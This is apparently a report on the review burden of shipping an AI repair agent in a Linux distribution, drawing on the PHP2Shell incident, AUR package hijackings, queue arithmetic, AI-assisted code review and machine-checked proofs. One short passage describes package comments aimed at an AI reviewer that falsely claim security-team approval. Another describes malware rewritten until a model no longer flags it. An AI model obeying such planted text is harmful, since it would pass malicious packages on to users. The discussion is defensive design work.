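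The Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators act against a company, but it doesn't provide compensation to a user whose laptop won't start. Users may be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product destroys someone's family photos, the manufacturer may have to pay for the loss. The directive exempts open source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it.

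In the laptop example, the user lost a day but no files, so they might get no compensation under this directive even if a company had supplied the agent. Other national laws or a support contract might help. With a volunteer distribution, the user would probably have no claim against anyone, and most open source licences disclaim liability as far as the law allows.

A project can owe users a response even when it owes them no money. The project invited users to trust the agent by putting it in the archive, and it can warn other people or disable the faulty part. Waiting to settle who is legally at fault would leave those people exposed. The project can respond promptly without admitting liability by describing what happened, publishing a fix and saying which questions are still open.

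Debian can't order anyone to handle reports of damage caused by an agent, because its constitution doesn't oblige anyone to work for the project. Having people to handle them therefore has to be a condition for keeping the agent in the archive. Before the agent ships, at least two people should agree to receive the reports, and the project should publish their shared address and authorize them to disable the agent in an update. If all of them leave and nobody replaces them, the archive's administrators should disable the agent themselves.

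## How much review volunteers can sustain

An agent needs people to review it, test its updates and send out urgent fixes, as well as people to answer reports. The volunteers who could do this already look after other packages.

### The people available

Only 41% of Debian's developers took part in its vote on AI. Debian requires far fewer votes for an option to be valid. The minimum is 1.5 times the square root of the number of developers, which came to 48.49. Reviewing an agent takes part of every week, rather than the one evening needed to vote, so probably far fewer developers could do it regularly.

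In Fedora, the shortage is easiest to see in the bug tracker. In *Bug-monitoring expectations and Fedora GNOME packages*, Brockmeier (2026) counted nearly 750 open reports under a group of 21 people who maintain parts of the GNOME desktop, but couldn't tell how many of them were still active. Many of these maintainers work for Red Hat, so the problem isn't limited to volunteers. One of them, Owen Taylor, admitted ignoring hundreds of reports and said clearing them would have been close to a full-time job.

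Fedora's rules require maintainers to deal with bugs in a timely manner, yet an automatic reply to some bug reports told users that nobody was actively monitoring them. The engineering committee, FESCo, had that sentence removed in April 2026, but Brockmeier points out that the reports get no more attention than before. A report that an agent has deleted someone's files could easily get lost among them.

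### More reports, and better ones

AI has made security reports much easier to write but not much easier to check. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. He stopped paying rewards for security reports on 1 February 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about functions and crashes that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that reports kept arriving in large numbers after that, but most were now good.

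Good reports need longer review because it takes hours or days to establish whether each one describes a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Few include a fix, and several people often run the same tools and report the same problem. Stenberg's team can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it, so the scarce resource is the judgement of people who know the code.

The security team for the programming language PHP issued 15 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) between 1 July and 14 October 2026. It closed another 106 reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to figures the team published in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). If each CVE came from one report, the team made about eight decisions a week, and roughly seven in eight were rejections. It still had a backlog. Daubois says ruling out a false crash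 report takes as long as confirming a real bug.

Distributions receive the resulting fixes. Debian 13.7, a collected update released in September 2026, includes fixes from 92 security advisories and corrections to 106 packages (Markovic, 2026). Debian had already published the advisories separately (Debian, 2026), so the update gathers earlier work that was spread over time.

Later that month, one Debian kernel update listed 1,313 CVEs. That number exaggerates the work, because the kernel project has assigned CVEs by its own rules since 2024 and some of the entries concern older kernels, according to Pixel Magazine's *Debian 13 soma 1.313 falhas no kernel e obriga a atualizar já* (2026). Debian had one package to build and test, although nobody could realistically have read the whole list. The increase is still real, and kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a graph showing how steep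 it is, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). Canonical has responded by moving its stable updates to a two-week cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). The episode became known as PHP2Shell, after a leaked tool for exploiting the flaws.

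The first flaw involved PHP's memory limit. When a request reached the limit, PHP stopped what it was doing, sometimes halfway through building a piece of data, and later treated the unfinished data as complete. An attacker could control when PHP stopped by sending a specially constructed form.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) admits that a developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes to many extensions. The security team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" of the team's decision process and resources.

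Calif, a security firm, audited PHP with the help of AI and reported a working attack on 11 August 2026. OpenAI reported the same root cause the same day. The PHP Foundation's paid developers made the repair their top priority and eventually worked on it through weekends. Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the repair touched 390 files because functions all over PHP relied on the old behaviour. The developers finished on 18 October.

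Everyone who knew about the PHP flaws was supposed to keep them secret until Thursday 22 October. Screenshots and CVE numbers spread online on Tuesday afternoon, and PHP released the fixes about 23 hours later, on Wednesday. Chainguard, a company that supplies its own builds of open source software, had already shipped them. Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused the company of breaking the embargo.

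Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks had justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up, but Arghire (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Even so, an early fix protects one supplier's customers while showing attackers where to look on everyone else's machines.

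Much of the advice that spread during the leak was wrong. The most repeated suggestion was to turn off a setting for tracking uploads, which helps only with the second flaw. None of the articles Daubois read included the official first choice for the memory flaw, which was to remove the memory limit. An agent that searched the web that day for a way to protect a server could easily have applied the wrong setting and told its user that the server was safe.

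After PHP released the fix, others still had to package and install it. A volunteer maintainer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages on the new schedule, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). HYVOR, a software company, runs its products on FrankenPHP, a packaged form of PHP. PHP published its fix at 14:00, but the FrankenPHP package HYVOR needed appeared at 17:47, according to HYVOR's *Incident Log* (2026), and HYVOR turned off image uploads while it waited. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other administrators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had arrived.

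Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The feared wave of attacks didn't come, and by late October SC Media UK had published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of mass attacks, because the quick response may have prevented them.

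The most useful lesson for a distribution is that an embargo can end at any moment. At least two people should be able to build, test and publish a fix for a privileged agent within hours, and they should practise beforehand. The announcement should give one command that shows whether a machine has the fix. PHP issued fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, although the faulty design is much older, so a distribution that still supported an earlier version would have had to adapt a 390-file change itself. A small distribution should therefore support only one version of its agent at a time.

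### Checking 13,000 orphaned packages

After the June attacks on the AUR, the obvious suggestion was to check every abandoned package. The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers’ secrets* reported roughly 13,000 such packages.

If each check takes 20 minutes, enough to read a build script and see what it downloads, the work comes to about 4,300 hours. Twenty volunteers who each give three hours a week would need 72 weeks to finish, and by then the earliest checks would be more than a year old. At the November count of 14,119 orphans, they would need 78 weeks.

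Checking a package only when someone asks to adopt it takes far less time. If 30 requests arrive in a normal week, the team needs ten of its 60 hours. The team would still have struggled in June, when attackers adopted more than 1,900 packages in nine days, because checking those would have taken about 630 hours, or more than ten weeks. But the packages would have stayed locked until they were checked, which would have kept users safe while honest applicants faced a long wait.

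### How a queue gets out of hand

A review team can look as if it is coping until shortly before it stops coping. Suppose a team can review ten packages a week on average. Packages arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and the team handles them in order. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

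with both rates measured per week. At nine arrivals a week, W is 1 / (10 − 9), or one week. At 9.9 arrivals, it is 1 / (10 − 9.9), or ten weeks. The workload has risen by 10% and the delay has become ten times as long. At ten arrivals or more, the queue keeps growing.

The same effect appears when reviewers are absent. If the team takes two weeks off while nine packages arrive each week, 18 extra packages pile up. With spare capacity for one review a week, the team needs about 18 weeks to clear them. At 9.9 arrivals a week, clearing the extra packages takes almost four years.

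Real teams don't behave exactly like this, because reviewers work harder when the queue is long and some contributors give up. But small changes in workload or capacity can still have large effects. If a team with nine arrivals a week accepts an agent that adds one more review to its weekly workload, it will never catch up. If the team could instead complete one more review a week, the ten-week delay would fall to about six days.

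### Ways to close the gap

Volunteers can improve review with the least extra work by reserving deep review for components with special privileges, as openSUSE does. Two people then spend several hours on an agent's helper, while a wallpaper package gets the ordinary check. This fails when a dangerous component looks harmless, as xz did, because a list of privileged services would not have included a compression library. The deep review should therefore cover every library that the privileged helper loads.

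A distribution can also carry fewer packages. In the Arch forum, seth suggested asking the maintainers of packages that look neglected to respond within three months or lose them. Another user objected that some software is finished, and that a card game shouldn't need a pointless update to prove that someone cares. A yearly message that the maintainer can answer with one click would meet that objection. But people who still want a removed package may install it from npm.

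Delaying releases doesn't itself add work for reviewers, but urgent fixes like those for PHP2Shell have to be exempt from the delay. Each exemption takes a reviewer away from the ordinary queue, so the delay saves less work than it seems to.

Limits on new accounts helped Arch stop the June attack, but they also turn away newcomers, whom a project short of reviewers needs. They don't prevent all impersonation either. The Next Web reports that the AUR attackers forged the author details on their changes to pass them off as the work of a long-standing maintainer, whose account had not been compromised. A fairer limit would let new accounts submit work immediately but hold any change to a privileged package until an established reviewer had read it.

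The strongest evidence is for paying reviewers. The PHP Foundation says several people could not have worked full time on the repair without funding. It had hired one developer in July to help with security reports and another in September for preventive work. But funding didn't help in 2024, when a paid contractor found the problem but the team couldn't choose a solution. The PHP security team has since started moving to majority decisions.

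Funding can also end. Fedora's automatic crash-reporting tool depended on Red Hat developers. When Red Hat stopped assigning anyone to it, no volunteer took over, and Fedora plans to remove the tool. A distribution shouldn't rely on a one-year grant to ship an agent unless it has decided what will happen to the agent after the grant ends.

Distributions could share the work of review, since they package much the same software. When openSUSE published its findings on deepin, Arch's packager recognised that they applied to Arch too. To review an agent, several distributions could divide up its upstream code and publish signed notes on the exact version each had read.

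Distributions can't share the review of their own changes. Debian's weak keys came from its own change to OpenSSL, so even a perfect shared review of the original code would have missed the flaw. Each distribution also has different polkit rules and services. Fabio Valentini of FESCo gave an example from Fedora, where GNOME's changes to its D-Bus interfaces can crash another desktop, and the GNOME developers may not consider this a bug. Sharing unpublished flaws also requires more people to keep each one secret.

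### AI as a reviewer

PHP2Shell suggests that AI-assisted reviewers can find important flaws in code that experts have studied for years. It also shows that one scan is not enough. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, earlier in 2026, but says the full impact of the memory problem became clear only with the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz.

PHP's security team now uses an OpenAI system called Daybreak Red to test whether reported attacks work, group reports with the same cause, and suggest which to read first. A person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. This division of labour seems right for distributions too. One reader of Brockmeier's article regretted that nobody had tried AI on Fedora's neglected bug reports, where a wrong grouping would do little harm.

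False alarms are tolerable if they are quick to check. Suppose a model examines 1,000 package updates, one of which is malicious, and that it catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will raise about 21 alarms on average, of which 20 are false. At 20 minutes each, a volunteer can check them in about seven hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000 updates.

In this invented example, a volunteer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may also dismiss the real one, much as users stop reading permission prompts, and one malicious update in ten raises no alarm. An attacker who can run the same model privately will keep rewriting the malware until the model no longer flags it. According to seth, finding packages that match a known attack is much easier than recognising malware in general, and an AI check gives "an opinion, not a guarantee". Stenberg sees a related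 weakness in curl's reports, where AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at determining whether they matter for security.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose a developer asks a model to write an agent's helper, and the model writes the code as if a certain polkit call waits for the user's answer, when it doesn't. If the same model reviews the code, it will probably repeat the mistake and approve it.

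It is hard to say how often this happens. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and Stenberg receives many duplicates, so different people using AI often notice the same things. They may also overlook the same things, but duplicate reports can't show what everybody missed.

A distribution can measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap. Volunteers put 20 known flaws into copies of the helper, including a missing permission check and a call that identifies the wrong process, and record which ones each reviewer misses. Running a second model is worthwhile if it catches flaws the first one misses. The reviewing model should come from a different company than the one that wrote the code, and it shouldn't see the author's explanation, which could lead it to repeat the author's mistake.

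The package can also contain text aimed at the reviewer, such as a claim in a comment that the security team has already approved a file. An AI reviewer therefore needs its own sandbox, with no signing keys and no power to accept a package.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

A mathematical proof avoids some of these problems because a small, well-tested program checks every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

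The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into mathematical statements, and Claude proved them for every input up to 64 MB. The proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

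OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. No volunteer could read them, but none needs to, because the proof checker verifies them. While working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

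These results are strong but narrow. They apply only to the parts of each library that the tests use, and to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers have, running in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. A distribution that compiles the same library for an ordinary PC gets a different file, which the proof doesn't directly cover.

More importantly for agents, a program that is proven not to crash can still do harm. A helper that turns off the firewall without asking and then exits normally would satisfy this kind of proof, as would a backdoor that copies SSH keys without a memory error. It would be more useful to prove that an agent's helper never changes the system unless polkit has approved that exact action. A helper with five actions is small enough to make this realistic. Volunteers would still have to read the statement carefully, because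 a proof of the wrong statement is worthless, but a page of definitions is much easier to review than the whole program.

Flaws can also remain in anything a proof doesn't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a compression program verified with Lean, a programming language and proof tool. The author found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by working on compiled programs, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. Distributions should still fuzz and sandbox verified software.

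### A review budget for one agent

This example uses a small distribution that publishes a release every six months and wants to ship one agent. The agent has a few skills and a privileged helper that can perform five repairs. It comes without a model, but the project recommends one it has tested. The hours below are estimates of people's time for the first release, excluding the time computers spend running tests. A project should replace these estimates with its own records afterwards.

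| Work in one release | Assumption for the repair agent | Agent that can make repairs | Agent that can only diagnose |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First review of the program, skills, sandbox and helper | Two people, 12 hours each | 24 | 10 |
| Writing behavioural tests and a script that requests forbidden actions | Ten scenarios | 16 | 10 |
| Routine updates, including reading the test results | One a fortnight, two hours each | 26 | 26 |
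| Second reader for changes to permissions, instructions or the helper | Four changes, three hours each | 12 | 3 |
| Urgent fixes | Three fixes, two people for three hours each | 18 | 12 |
| Reports from users | An hour and a half each week | 39 | 20 |
| Practising a rollback and switching the agent off | Once | 5 | 3 |
| **Total hours** | | **140** | **84** |

Two volunteers who each give three hours a week have 156 hours in six months. Work on the repair agent would take 90% of that, leaving about the same margin as in the queue with nine arrivals a week and no time for other packages. They would need a third trained person in any case, because two of the tasks require two people and volunteers take holidays. Later releases should take fewer hours because volunteers can build on the first review and its tests.

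If the project can't find 140 hours, it should drop the helper and ship an agent that only diagnoses faults and explains repairs. That cuts the total to 84 hours and removes the most dangerous component. Leaving out the skills could save a little more time. The project shouldn't skip the second reader, the urgent fixes or the user reports, because that work protects people after a mistake.

If volunteers can provide fewer than 84 hours of review, the distribution should leave the agent out of its archive. If it loses those hours after release, perhaps because a volunteer changes jobs, the remaining volunteers should first stop accepting new features and then send an update that removes the helper.
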